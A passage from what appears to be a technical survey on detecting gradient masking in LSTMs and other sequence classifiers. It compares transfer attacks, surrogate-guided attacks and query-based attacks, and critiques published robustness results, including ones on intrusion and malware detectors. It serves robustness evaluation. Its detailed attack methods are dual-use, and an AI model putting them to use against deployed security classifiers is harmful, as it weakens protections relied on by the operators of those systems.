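Here $\pi$ is one way of assigning a character or a blank to each frame, and $y^{t}_{\pi_t}$ is the probability the network gives to that character or blank at frame $t$. Every frame's output enters the loss, so part of the gradient reaches each frame's input without passing through any other time step. Carlini and Wagner don't discuss this, but it follows from the architecture. Even if the gradient between distant frames vanished, the attacker could still use this part to change the network's output at each frame.

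An LSTM that gives one answer after the last step has no such short route. Gong and Poellabauer's speech model gave one label for a whole recording, so the near-zero early gradients they found in it are compatible with DeepSpeech's failure. To measure how much the short route matters, one could attack the same network twice, once through the loss at every frame and once through the last frame's output alone, and compare the gradients at the start of the recording.

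## Attacks carried over from another model

Extra steps and restarts still rely on the LSTM's own gradients, but a transfer attack does not. The evaluator makes adversarial examples on a different model, called the surrogate, and feeds them to the LSTM. If they fool the LSTM on inputs where a well-run white-box attack failed, the LSTM's gradients are probably masked. The evaluator learns much less from a transfer attack that fails.

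### Why adversarial examples transfer

Models trained for the same task can have loss gradients that point in similar directions, as Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) note in *GENADA*, a paper on attacking time-series classifiers. A change that raises one model's loss then tends to raise the other's. For a small L2 step of length $\varepsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

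$$\varepsilon\,\|g_t\|\cos\theta,$$

where $g_t$ is the target's gradient and $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A step along $g_t$ itself would raise the loss by $\varepsilon\|g_t\|$, so the cosine is the share of the effect that carries over. In an input of 1,000 numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.03 or −0.03. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.2 is only a fifth as good as the target's own gradient, but it is still about six times as good as a random step that happens to help.

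The similarity between two models depends on their size and how they were trained. Mądry and colleagues found that when image classifiers were larger or had trained against stronger attacks, fewer adversarial examples transferred between them and their gradients were less correlated.

The formula relies on the target's gradient, though, and masking makes that gradient a poor guide. A surrogate may then succeed because its gradient disagrees with the target's. Take the earlier example of a nearly closed gate, with loss $\sigma(40x-8)-0.05x$ and a budget of 0.3. FGSM moves left and misses the large rise on the right. Now make a surrogate by dividing the sum inside the gate by four:

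$$L_s(x) = \sigma(10x-2) - 0.05x.$$

At the original input, this gate has a value of 0.12 and the surrogate's loss has a slope of about +1. FGSM on the surrogate therefore moves right, to $x = 0.3$, where the original loss is 0.967 higher than at the start. The attack transfers even though the two gradients have opposite signs. An evaluator looking for masking shouldn't discard a surrogate just because its gradients differ from the LSTM's.

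### Running the test

The evaluator trains the surrogates on the LSTM's training data, with the same preprocessing so that $\varepsilon$ means the same thing for every model. The test should use only inputs that all the models classify correctly before the attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this so that existing errors don't count as successful attacks. The evaluator then runs PGD on each surrogate and checks that it succeeds there, because if an attack can't fool its own surrogate, its failure on the LSTM is weak evidence of robustness. Finally, the evaluator runs the LSTM on the same examples, unchanged.

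The transferred attack needs to be compared with the best white-box attack on the LSTM and with random noise, all at the same $\varepsilon$. A large enough change to the input can lower any model's accuracy without exploiting a weakness that the models share. Wang and colleagues warn that this can inflate transfer results at 16/255, a common $\varepsilon$ for images, and they use 4/255 for their main test.

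The noise control should use as many tries per sequence as the transfer attack. Independent noise at each time step may partly cancel out inside the LSTM, so it is useful to add a second control that applies the perturbation made for one sequence to a different sequence. The perturbation keeps its size and its pattern over time but no longer fits the input.

The evaluator should compare the attacks input by input, because transferred examples that succeed less often overall can still fool the LSTM on sequences that PGD missed. Suppose PGD fools the LSTM on 600 of 1,000 sequences, and the transferred examples fool it on 300, including 120 of the 400 that PGD missed. Robust accuracy is then at most 28%, rather than the 40% measured with PGD alone. If noise fools the LSTM on only 10 of those 400 sequences, noise alone doesn't explain the drop.

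### Why a failed transfer shows little

Wang and colleagues attacked two ResNet-50 image classifiers, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained to resist attack. With a budget of 4/255, direct PGD fooled the ordinary model on every image, but examples made on the robust model fooled it on only 5.6%. An evaluator who ran only the transfer attack would have measured about 94% robust accuracy for a model that had none. Examples made on the ordinary model fooled the robust model on 0.4% of images, compared with 32.2% for direct PGD.

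Changing the surrogate can turn a failed transfer attack into a successful one. PGD examples from the ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded against an attention-based classifier with ordinary training on 3.0% of images, while examples from a robust attention-based model succeeded on 71.4%. That test used the larger budget of 16/255, so some of the successes may come from general distortion.

Masked models can also pass the usual check, which is that a white-box attack should beat a transferred one. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2022) reports that recent defences for image classifiers generally passed this check even though their gradients were masked. One of them kept 42.0% accuracy under PGD but only 1.1% under a better attack.

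### Choosing surrogates

Baronov and colleagues advise training the surrogate on the same data and, ideally, giving it a similar architecture and settings. That makes sense for an attacker who wants as many examples as possible to transfer, but an evaluator also needs surrogates that don't share the suspected fault. If an LSTM's gradients vanish at early time steps because its forget gate values are low, a copy trained from another random seed will probably have the same problem.

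It therefore helps to use surrogates that differ from the LSTM in known ways:

| Surrogate | Main difference from the LSTM | Likely explanation if only this surrogate succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Same LSTM from another seed | Different starting weights | A quirk of the one trained model |
| LSTM with less saturated gates | Steeper gate slopes at ordinary inputs | Saturated gates |
| Convolutional or attention model | Short routes from early inputs to the output | Gradients that decay over time |

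The second kind may not need training. The evaluator can copy the LSTM, divide the sums inside its gates by a constant, as in the one-gate example, and check that the copy still classifies well. If it doesn't, the evaluator can instead train a new LSTM with a penalty on large weights.

Among models without recurrence, an attention model may be the better first choice for making adversarial examples. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) found that image examples made on ViT, an attention model, fooled Inception-v3, a convolutional network, much more often than examples made on Inception-v3 fooled ViT. It is unclear whether this holds for sequences.

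Several surrogates are better than one because each surrogate's gradient combines a direction that the models share with details specific to that model, and averaging the gradients cancels some of those details. For example, if the gradients of the LSTM and five surrogates are equally long and have pairwise cosines of 0.2, the average of the surrogates' gradients has a cosine of 0.33 with the LSTM's gradient. The evaluator should also attack each surrogate separately and keep any example that fools the LSTM, because averaging can dilute a useful direction found in only one surrogate's gradient.

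### The speech experiment

When Papernot and colleagues attacked an LSTM in 2016, they left attacks through a substitute model to future work. Gong and Poellabauer tried one the following year. Their target, WaveRNN, takes six seconds of raw audio (96,000 samples) and splits it into 150 frames of 40 milliseconds. Convolutional layers process each frame separately. A 64-unit LSTM layer then reads the frames in order, and the network outputs one label for the whole recording.

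The gradient was close to zero for the first 60,000 samples, or about 94 of the 150 frames. Gong and Poellabauer believe this problem is inherent in recurrent networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) claims that LSTM gradients for long-term dependencies cannot vanish. Both claims are too strong, because the decay depends on the forget gates. Gates of 0.9 over the last 56 frames would reduce the cell-path gradient to about 0.3% of its size, which could look like zero on a plot without stopping FGSM.

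Padding may have made the problem worse. The recordings lasted 4.46 seconds on average, and Gong and Poellabauer padded shorter ones with zeros to reach six seconds. If the zeros came at the end, they filled about 24,600 of the last 36,000 samples in an average recording, so most of the region with useful gradients contained no speech.

To get around the vanishing gradients, they built a surrogate called WaveCNN. It has the same design for the layers that process single frames, but it joins their outputs together and passes them through more convolutional layers instead of an LSTM. Its gradients covered the whole recording. They trained both models separately on three tasks, where the two had similar accuracy, and attacked WaveCNN with two steps of FGSM. The table shows how the resulting examples changed each model's error rate:

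| Task | ε | WaveRNN (target) | WaveCNN (surrogate) | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 2 classes | 0.02 | 12% → 31% | 12% → 25% | 50% |
| Emotion, 2 classes | 0.015 | 16% → 48% | 15% → 42.5% | 50% |
| Speaker, 4 classes | 0.032 | 31% → 62% | 29% → 44% | 75% |

Gong and Poellabauer scaled the audio to between 0 and 1, so a budget of 0.02 is 2% of the full range. Their results show that WaveRNN was not robust at these budgets, but they don't show that its gradients were masked, because the paper reports no direct attack on WaveRNN. FGSM on WaveRNN itself might have done just as much damage.

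It's also strange that the examples harmed WaveRNN more than the model they were made for. WaveRNN may have been more sensitive to noise of any kind. Gong and Poellabauer tested white noise on ten human listeners, but they report no such test on the models. The two classes in the emotion task were almost equal in size, so a model that gave every recording the same label would have an error rate of about 50%. Noise that pushed WaveRNN towards one label could therefore produce an error rate close to the 48% they measured.

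WaveRNN's error rate barely changed at small perturbation budgets and then rose quickly past a certain point, while WaveCNN's rose linearly. One would expect a sudden rise if the perturbation flipped saturated gates, but ordinary noise could also start to overwhelm the model at that point.

Gong and Poellabauer suggest that the examples transferred because the two models' frame-processing layers had learned similar features. In that case, the perturbation may have corrupted each frame before it reached the LSTM, and the result would provide little evidence about how the LSTM's gates behave.

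Three further tests on the same recordings would make the experiment much more informative:

- Attack WaveRNN directly with FGSM and PGD at the same budgets.
- Give both models random noise of the same size.
- Apply WaveCNN's perturbation only to the first 60,000 samples, and compare it with a direct attack on the same stretch.

If the early perturbation fools WaveRNN where noise and the direct attack fail, that is strong evidence of masking over time. If it has no effect, WaveRNN's state may no longer hold information about those samples, and the near-zero gradients would be accurate.

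The closest later study is Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras's *A systematic evaluation of adversarial attacks against speech emotion recognition models* (2024). They attacked networks that combine convolutional and LSTM layers. Both white-box and black-box attacks significantly reduced the models' performance, so direct attacks can work on recurrent speech models. But these networks used features extracted from the audio, so the result doesn't show what a direct attack on WaveRNN would have done.

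### Direct and transferred attacks on other recurrent models

In *Securing Virtual Reality Experiences*, Kundu, Denton and colleagues (2025) provide the direct comparison that the speech experiment lacks. They attacked models that detect motion sickness in users of virtual-reality headsets. Their LSTM had six layers and read 90 time steps, so its early gradients could easily vanish. The table shows its accuracy on two datasets at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The CNN-LSTM has both convolutional and LSTM layers.

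| Model used to make the examples | Simulation 2021: FGSM | Simulation 2021: PGD | Gameplay: FGSM | Gameplay: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The LSTM itself | 52% | 28% | 64% | 44% |
| GRU | 80% | 42% | 71% | 60% |
| CNN-LSTM | 89% | 48% | 59% | 62% |

Without an attack, the LSTM's accuracy was 91% on Simulation 2021 and 93% on Gameplay. Direct PGD lowered accuracy more than any transferred attack in the table, so the LSTM's own gradients were clearly useful. On Gameplay, FGSM examples from the CNN-LSTM lowered accuracy five points more than direct FGSM did, but direct PGD lowered it by another 15 points. The five-point gap would look like masking on its own, but the transferred examples had only beaten a weak white-box attack.

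This is good evidence against severe masking, but it doesn't rule out masking on some inputs. Kundu and colleagues give only overall accuracies, so the transferred examples may have succeeded on sequences where PGD failed. Both surrogates also contain recurrent layers, so their gradients may miss the same adversarial examples that the LSTM's gradients miss.

Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, tested detectors that look for malicious messages on a car's internal network. The attacker starts with a malicious message and changes it until the detector accepts it. Before the attack, a two-layer LSTM caught 89% of malicious messages with random values. The next table shows how much an attack called DeepFool reduced that share. The last column is the largest change to any field in a message,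 averaged over messages, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model used to make the examples | Drop in detection | Average largest change |
|---|---|---|
| The LSTM itself | 59.9 points | 0.79 |
| Same design, trained on separate data | 21.2 points | 0.69 |
| Four-layer LSTM | 21.2 points | 0.76 |
| Two-layer GRU | 22.2 points | 0.70 |
| Four-layer GRU | 24.8 points | 0.76 |
| Feedforward autoencoder | 0.9 points | 0.19 |
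| LSTM autoencoder (CANdito) | 0.2 points | 0.01 |

Attacks using the LSTM's own gradients were more than twice as effective as those using any surrogate's. Even when the surrogate was an LSTM of the same design, training it on separate data removed most of the effect, which is another reason to consider a failed transfer weak evidence of robustness. But the successful attacks changed the messages a lot, so we can learn little from this experiment about robustness to small changes.

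CANdito, which reconstructs a window of 40 messages, seems to show the opposite pattern. A direct attack lowered its detection rate by 9.0 points, while examples from the four-layer GRU lowered it by 12.0. The transferred attack may have lowered it more because it changed the messages by 0.76 on average, compared with 0.01 for the direct attack. The direct attack also rounded each field to a valid value after every step, which may have erased small changes before they could add up. A fair test would set the same limit on the size of the changes for both attacks.

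The strongest sign of masking comes from an LSTM that Baronov and colleagues trained on PowerCons, a dataset of 144-step time series. FGSM changed the model's prediction on 36.1% of the test series, but a ten-step version did so on only 11.3%. In the other eight combinations of model and dataset, the ten-step attack succeeded more often than FGSM. A separate network that they trained to generate perturbations changed the LSTM's prediction on 67.4% of the PowerCons test series.

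The ten-step attack therefore missed many successful changes. Its smaller steps may have got stuck in a region that the large single step jumped past, which would fit Croce and Hein's finding that large steps often worked best on masked image classifiers. The generator's success is also hard to explain as a push towards one class, because that would change only about half of the LSTM's predictions if it predicted its two classes about equally often.

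But Baronov and colleagues trained the generator by backpropagating through the LSTM, so its success shows that the LSTM's gradients were useful when combined over many training series. They also used budgets from 0.3 to 0.4 without stating which one applies to each result, and reported the best of several generators. PGD with restarts and a logit loss might match the generator's results. Baronov and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on PowerCons, and the ten-step attack fooled it on 88.7% of the series. Trying those adversarial examples on the LSTM would be an easy and more direct test for masking.

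### Using a surrogate to guide the attack

Examples made entirely on a surrogate contain details that don't help against the target. Naseer and colleagues reduce this problem by using both models during the attack. Let $f$ and $h$ be the logits of the target and the surrogate, and let $S$ be the cosine similarity between two sets of logits. One part of their attack raises

$$\log\frac{e^{S(f(x'),\,h(x'))}}{e^{S(f(x),\,f(x'))}+e^{S(f(x'),\,h(x'))}}.$$

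One part of the attack's objective pushes the target's output away from its original value and towards the surrogate's output on the changed input. The other part rescales the target's logits, multiplies them by the surrogate's, and raises the cross-entropy loss of the result. The changed input $x'$ passes through both models, so the surrogate can supply part of the gradient when the target's gradient is unhelpful.

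They tested the attack on image classifiers, including some trained with label smoothing, which had masked their gradients. Label smoothing replaces a label of 100% for the correct class with a lower number. In one experiment, more label smoothing raised a model's accuracy under PGD from 0% to about 75%, but the guided attack later showed that much of this robustness was false. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with a budget of 8/255.

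| Training method | PGD, 100 steps | Guided attack, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 25.6% | 23.4% |
| TRADES | 28.3% | 25.4% |
| Feature Scattering | 42.0% | 1.1% |
| Adversarial Vertex Mixup | 43.2% | 1.9% |

The first two models serve as a control. Guidance lowered their accuracy by only two or three points but removed almost all of the apparent robustness of the other two. The surrogate doesn't need to match the target closely. On CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with only 10 classes, a ResNet-18 trained with Feature Scattering kept 28.3% accuracy when a large network guided the attack and 30.1% when a network with a quite different design did.

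However, much of the improvement on CIFAR-100 did not require a surrogate. APGD with AutoAttack's logit loss alone reduced the Feature Scattering model's accuracy to 3.0%, and adding guidance lowered it to 0.7%. An evaluator should therefore try a logit loss before building a guided attack.

For an LSTM, a convolutional surrogate could supply gradients at early time steps where the LSTM's own gradients vanish. Naseer and colleagues didn't test recurrent networks, so this use is plausible but not established. A simpler option is to start PGD on the LSTM from the transferred example. In the one-gate case, that starting point is $x = 0.3$, where the gate is open and the target's own gradient points in the right direction.

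## Attacks that use no gradients

A gradient-free attack works on the LSTM directly and needs only its outputs. The attacker queries the model with changed inputs and uses the results to choose the next change. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) notes that these attacks should normally be weaker than white-box attacks unless something like obfuscated gradients interferes with the white-box attack. If a gradient-free attack succeeds where a well-run PGD attack failed, that suggests masking, as it does with a transfer attack.

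### Finite differences and ZOO

An attacker without gradients can estimate them with the same finite differences that an evaluator uses to check backpropagation. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) applies the method to one input number at a time. It raises and lowers the number by a small step $h$, then divides the difference between the two losses by $2h$ to estimate the slope. The attacker can then use these slopes in place of the gradient in an ordinary attack.

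Estimating the slope for each number takes two queries, so one full gradient for a 299 × 299 colour image takes 536,406. ZOO therefore picks 128 numbers at random, estimates their slopes and updates only those numbers. For large images, it starts with a coarse 32 × 32 perturbation stretched over the image and refines it later. An attack on a time series could similarly choose one perturbation value for every ten steps and interpolate between them.

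ZOO's loss compares the logarithms of the output probabilities, because the probabilities barely change when a model is confident. An evaluator with access to the LSTM should use the logits instead, as in a gradient attack.

### Random directions: SPSA and NES

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) changes every input number at once. It draws $n$ vectors $v_j$ of random +1s and −1s and averages

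$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{f(x+\delta v_j)-f(x-\delta v_j)}{2\delta}\,v_j ,$$

where $f$ is the loss and $\delta$ is the difference step. Each term mixes the effects of all the input numbers, but the unwanted effects tend to cancel out in the average. Natural evolution strategies (NES) work in much the same way with normally distributed random numbers.

More directions give a better estimate but need more queries. *BOND* (2025), a paper on training through black-box functions, also points out this trade-off. If the loss is linear and the input has $p$ numbers, the cosine between the true gradient and an estimate from $n$ directions is about $1/\sqrt{1+(p-1)/n}$. With $n = p$, the cosine is only 0.71, while central differences recover the gradient exactly with the same number of queries. Random directions are therefore useful mainly when a full gradient would take too many queries.

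*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) compared the three methods on an ordinary image classifier. With 2,048 finite-difference estimates per step, SPSA and NES reduced the classifier's accuracy from 75% to 2%, while ZOO reduced it to 43%. With 8,192 estimates, SPSA and NES reduced it to 0% and ZOO to 10%. However, the comparison left out ZOO's coarse-to-fine search and its method for choosing important pixels.

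### What a sequence costs

A central-difference gradient takes two queries per input value. That is 4,380 queries for two years of daily rainfall, temperature and evaporation (2,190 values), and 192,000 for the 96,000 audio samples in Gong and Poellabauer's speech model. A 100-step attack would need 438,000 queries on the weather series and 19.2 million on the audio. The next table shows how accurate an SPSA estimate, which uses fewer queries, would be if the loss were linear.

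| Random directions | Queries per step | Cosine, weather series | Cosine, audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| 8,192 | 16,384 | 0.89 | 0.28 |

Grouping time steps into blocks also reduces the number of queries. With ten-day blocks for each weather variable, estimating a gradient takes 438 queries. The speech model splits its audio into 150 frames, so using one direction per frame takes 300 queries. Adding a constant to a whole frame only shifts the baseline of the sound wave, which may not affect the model's output, so a short wave or random pattern would be a better direction.

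If an LSTM reads in one direction and a change starts at step $t$, the states before $t$ stay the same, so the evaluator can store them and run the network only from $t$ onwards. This roughly halves the computation when the changes are spread evenly over the sequence. The evaluator can also use fewer queries by attacking only the sequences on which PGD failed.

### Random search: SimBA and Square Attack

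The Simple Black-box Attack (SimBA) uses random search, which doesn't estimate a gradient. It picks a direction $q$ from a fixed set, tries adding $\alpha q$ to the input, and keeps the change if it raises the loss. Otherwise it tries $-\alpha q$, and if that fails too, it moves on to another direction. In the simplest set, each direction changes one number in the input. Other sets use slow waves or wavelets (short waves that cover part of the sequence).

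Square Attack changes a random square of an image, usually by as much as the budget allows, and keeps the change if the loss rises. The squares shrink as the attack proceeds. For a time series, a window of consecutive steps can replace the square.

A query limit that is generous for a short input can be useless for a long one. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, uses SimBA with a limit of 1,000 queries to check for gradient masking. If SimBA changed one sample at a time, it could try at most about 1% of the samples in the six-second speech recording within that limit.

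### Attacks that use only the label

Some attacks need only the predicted class. *ReLATE+* (2025) describes Boundary Attack as starting from an input that the model already misclassifies and gradually reducing the perturbation while keeping the wrong label. HopSkipJump uses a binary search to find a point on the boundary between the classes. It then samples labels around that point to estimate which way the boundary faces, takes a step, and repeats.

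These attacks can work when the loss is flat around the original input, because they start on the other side of the decision boundary. The replacement test for early time steps can supply that starting point. If a spliced beginning changes the LSTM's predicted label, a binary search between the spliced input and the original takes ten queries to locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance between them. HopSkipJump can then search for a boundary point closer to the original.

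A low success rate may only mean that the attack ran out of queries. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports that, against its defence, HopSkipJump succeeded 18.7% of the time with at most 3,000 queries and Square Attack succeeded 24.3% of the time with at most 5,000. The paper treats these results as a sign of genuine robustness because gradient attacks succeeded about as often or more often. A plot of success rate against queries would make the case stronger. If the curve is still rising at the query limit, the evaluator should allow more queries.

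### Searching for replacement words

For text, the attacker can search over whole words. A common greedy method deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how much the correct class's score falls. It then works down the ranking, trying substitutes with similar meanings for each word and keeping the one that lowers the score most. It stops when the predicted label changes or when it has changed as many words as the budget allows.

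The film reviews that Papernot and colleagues attacked averaged 71 words, and their gradient attack changed about nine words per review. A greedy search that made nine changes and tried 50 substitutes for each would use about 521 queries on a review of that length, one for each word (71) and 50 for each of the nine changes (450). Swapping a word changes its vector by a large amount, so a gradient may predict the effect poorly, while the search measures it directly. But because the search changes one word at a time, it can miss a pair of substitutions that works only in combination.

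### A small difference step repeats the gradient's mistake

The earlier check on the nearly closed gate showed that a finite difference with a tiny step measures the same slope as backpropagation. ZOO's default step of 0.0001 therefore gives a slope of −0.037, and the attack moves away from the harmful change. The sign changes once the step exceeds about 0.08, and a step of 0.1 gives a slope of about +0.04, which moves the attack toward the harmful change.

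If the gate depends on many inputs, a larger step isn't enough. An example is the earlier version with 40 inputs of weight 1, with the weak opposing effect spread evenly over them. Moving one input by the full budget of 0.3 changes the sum inside the gate by only 0.3, but the gate reaches its midpoint only after a change of about 8. ZOO therefore gets the wrong sign for every input at any step within the budget. SimBA also fails if it changes one input at a time, because lowering each input raises the loss slightly.

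SPSA does little better in this case. With a step of 0.1, its average estimate still has the wrong sign. With a step of 0.3, the average has the right sign, but getting the sign right for 95% of the inputs takes roughly 2,000 directions, or 4,000 queries. Adding 0.1 to all 40 inputs at once finds the right direction with two queries.

In a real LSTM, a gate's weights for different measurements may have opposite signs, so the effects of raising all the measurements together could cancel out. Raising one measurement throughout a block pushes the sum inside a given gate in the same direction at each time step, at least through its direct input, because the network uses the same weights at every step. This is a good reason to use a separate block for each measurement.

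Random search can fail for the same reason. In the example of the tanh unit whose first input decides the class, lowering that input by 0.15 flips the label, but lowering it by 0.05 changes the final state by only about 10⁻¹⁰. That change is lost to rounding in 32-bit arithmetic, so SimBA discards the step. An evaluator should try several step sizes, including one equal to the perturbation budget.

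### ZOO makes tree models look robust

The same problem occurs in practice with models whose output changes in jumps. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) tests attacks on XGBoost, which sums the outputs of many decision trees, using four cybersecurity datasets. The table shows accuracy averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations, not robust accuracy at a single budget.

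| Dataset | No attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing URLs | 98.1% | 98.0% | 65.3% | 36.2% |
| UNSW-NB15, network intrusion | 97.4% | 88.6% | 80.6% | 29.9% |
| NF-ToN-IoT, device traffic | 99.8% | 97.3% | 51.6% | 46.0% |
| HIKARI-2021, encrypted traffic | 99.9% | 99.7% | 89.4% | 43.8% |

A decision tree's output is constant until an input crosses one of its thresholds, so most of the small output differences that ZOO measures are exactly zero. Tested with ZOO alone, XGBoost would have looked almost perfectly robust on three of the datasets. Extra queries don't explain why Square Attack succeeded more often, since on the phishing data it used 150 queries per input at each budget, compared with 980 for ZOO.

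On the phishing data, XGBoost's score also stayed the same when Rajhans and Khawarev gave ZOO more queries by raising the number of steps from 20 to 200. They conclude that the failure is intrinsic to the model's flat output, but these tests don't show that, because they varied the number of queries and not the size of the finite-difference step. A larger finite-difference step would cross more thresholds.

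An LSTM's output is smooth, so differences in its output are rarely exactly zero except through rounding. But a saturated gate resembles a decision tree's threshold, with a steep rise between two nearly flat regions. Relying on a single alternative to PGD can also be misleading. On a random forest for the UNSW-NB15 data, HopSkipJump left an average accuracy of 84.4%, while Square Attack left 18.4%.

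### SPSA and PixelDefend

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues re-attacked several image defences and gave an early demonstration that gradient-free attacks can expose masking. In the table, "earlier attack" means the type of attack used in the defence's original evaluation, which they reran under their own conditions.

| Defence | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Stronger attack | Accuracy under it |
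|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | 75% (transferred FGSM) | SPSA | 10% |
| JPEG compression | 15% (transferred PGD) | SPSA | 0% |
| Denoising network | 75% (transferred examples) | PGD through the whole defence | 0% |
| Random padding and resizing | 36% (fixed ensemble as surrogate) | Gradients averaged over the randomness | 1% |
| Training on PGD examples | 47% (PGD) | SPSA | 51% |

PixelDefend is the closest of these defences to an LSTM, and SPSA avoided PixelDefend's vanishing gradients by querying the complete defence. Uesato and colleagues used a difference step of 0.01, about a third of their perturbation budget if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They argue that finite differences can be more informative than the gradient when the loss surface is irregular.

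SPSA took so much computation that the PixelDefend test used only 100 images. The standard settings allowed 100 steps with 8,192 directions each and two queries per direction, or up to 1.6 million queries per image. Athalye and colleagues also broke PixelDefend with a redesigned gradient attack. In both cases where SPSA was the stronger attack, it was compared with transferred examples, not with a direct PGD attack on the complete defence.

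SPSA was slightly weaker than PGD overall against the network trained on PGD examples, and it succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. This is the pattern to expect without masking. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reported a similar result for another image classifier, which kept 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD.

### Randomness can defeat both kinds of attack

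Square Attack does not always circumvent gradient masking, though *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) says it does because it needs no gradients. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small denoising network in front of an image classifier and trained only the denoiser, for at most one pass through the data. This masked the gradients even though the model contained no operation that would obviously block them. They also built ensembles that picked one of three such models at random for each query. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

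| Attack | One model | Random ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps and 5 restarts | 88% | 89% |
| Square Attack | 1% | 74% |
| PGD with finite differences | 5% | 64% |
| PGD that skips the denoiser's gradient | 0% | 3% |

Both gradient-free attacks succeeded against the single model but mostly failed against the ensemble. A random search compares the loss before and after a change to the input. When a different model may answer each query, the attacker can't tell whether the loss rose because of the change or because another model answered.

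The gap was larger when the classifiers behind the denoisers had also trained on adversarial examples. The best such ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, which here included Square Attack. An adaptive attack designed for this defence reduced accuracy to 18.2%. That attack made adversarial examples using the classifiers without their denoisers, because the denoisers barely changed the images.

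Even without randomness, the gradient-free attack missed many adversarial examples that the adaptive attack found. A single model of this kind kept 92.4% accuracy under gradient attacks, 41.0% when Square Attack was added, and 15.2% under the adaptive attack. So a gradient-free attack can reveal masking and still greatly overstate the model's robustness.

These are all image models, but LSTM evaluators can run into the same problem by accidentally leaving dropout on. Boytsov and colleagues point out that the model then behaves like a random ensemble. If the randomness is a deliberate part of the model, the evaluator can use the same random seed for both queries in each comparison and average the differences over several seeds. The final adversarial examples still need testing with fresh randomness.

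### PGD and SimBA on time series

Gradient-free attacks sometimes beat PGD on forecasting models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, used PGD and the gradient-free attack SimBA on large pretrained forecasters across eight datasets, with 128 past values as input. PGD ran for 300 steps, while SimBA's query count varied with the budget and the set of directions. For TimesFM, UniTS and Moirai, PGD caused more damage than SimBA in 23 of the 24 combinations of dataset and model.

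On the fourth model, TimeMoE, SimBA raised the forecast error more than PGD did on all eight datasets. On weather data from Jena, SimBA raised it by an average of 41% and PGD by 4%. On solar-power data, the increases were 143% and 65%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that TimeMoE's gates disrupt the flow of gradients. SimBA's larger increases are good evidence that PGD missed harmful changes, though PGD might have found some of them with a different step size or more restarts.

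TimeMoE, which isn't a recurrent network, uses gates to choose which of several subnetworks process each part of the input, so a small change can switch the computation from one subnetwork to another. An LSTM's gates instead scale values smoothly and come close to switching only when they are saturated.

ZOO was the weakest attack in the same study, but it had a limit of 500 queries. The study's version uses one-sided differences, which need 129 queries for a full gradient of 128 inputs, so the limit allowed fewer than four full estimates. SimBA worked better with wavelet directions than with single time steps, as one would expect if some harmful changes require altering several time steps together.

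When their budget allowed changes to only part of the series, they changed the last time steps because those had the largest gradients. For an LSTM, that choice would defeat the purpose of the test, because if the gradients at early steps are masked, a search confined to the late steps can't find the early changes that a gradient attack missed.

In *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025) come closer to the comparison needed to evaluate an LSTM. They ran two gradient attacks, PGD and an iterated version of FGSM, and SimBA, which uses no gradients, on several time-series classifiers, including RNNAttention, which combines recurrence with attention. They generally gave the gradient attacks at least 40 steps and SimBA at least 1,300, with up to two queries per SimBA step.

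However, Sokerin and colleagues don't report separate SimBA results for RNNAttention, so it's unclear which attack worked best on the recurrent model. They do say that SimBA needed an excessive number of steps on some models. Their main score is also higher for attacks that are hard to detect, so it doesn't measure robustness alone. Attention gives early inputs a short route to the output, so a plain LSTM could behave differently.

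A direct comparison on some of the LSTMs discussed earlier would take few queries. Raj and colleagues' evaluation plan includes no gradient-free attack on their LSTM, but the model takes only 30 numbers as input, so one central-difference gradient needs 60 queries. Baronov and colleagues' LSTM for the PowerCons data is a better candidate, because their ten-step attack on it did much worse than FGSM. It takes 144 numbers as input, so SimBA can change each one in both directions with at most 288 queries per series. A second pass over blocks of 12 time steps would add at most 24 queries.

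## False and real robustness in other recurrent designs

Most of the LSTM studies discussed so far include no gradient-free attack. Researchers have tested for masking more directly in other networks that repeat one kind of computation over time or depth. Some of these networks lost almost all their apparent robustness under a better attack, while others kept much of it.

### Neural ODEs with adaptive solvers

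Each layer of a residual network adds a learned change $f(x)$ to the network's state $x$. A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, replaces the layers with a continuous process, $dx/dt = f(x)$, and a numerical solver computes the final state. The solver calls the same function $f$ repeatedly, much as a recurrent network reuses its weights at every time step.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, designed a neural ODE that seemed to resist attacks without any adversarial training. Its building block links two states:

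$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(-W^\top z - \gamma x), \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \sigma(W x - \gamma z).$$

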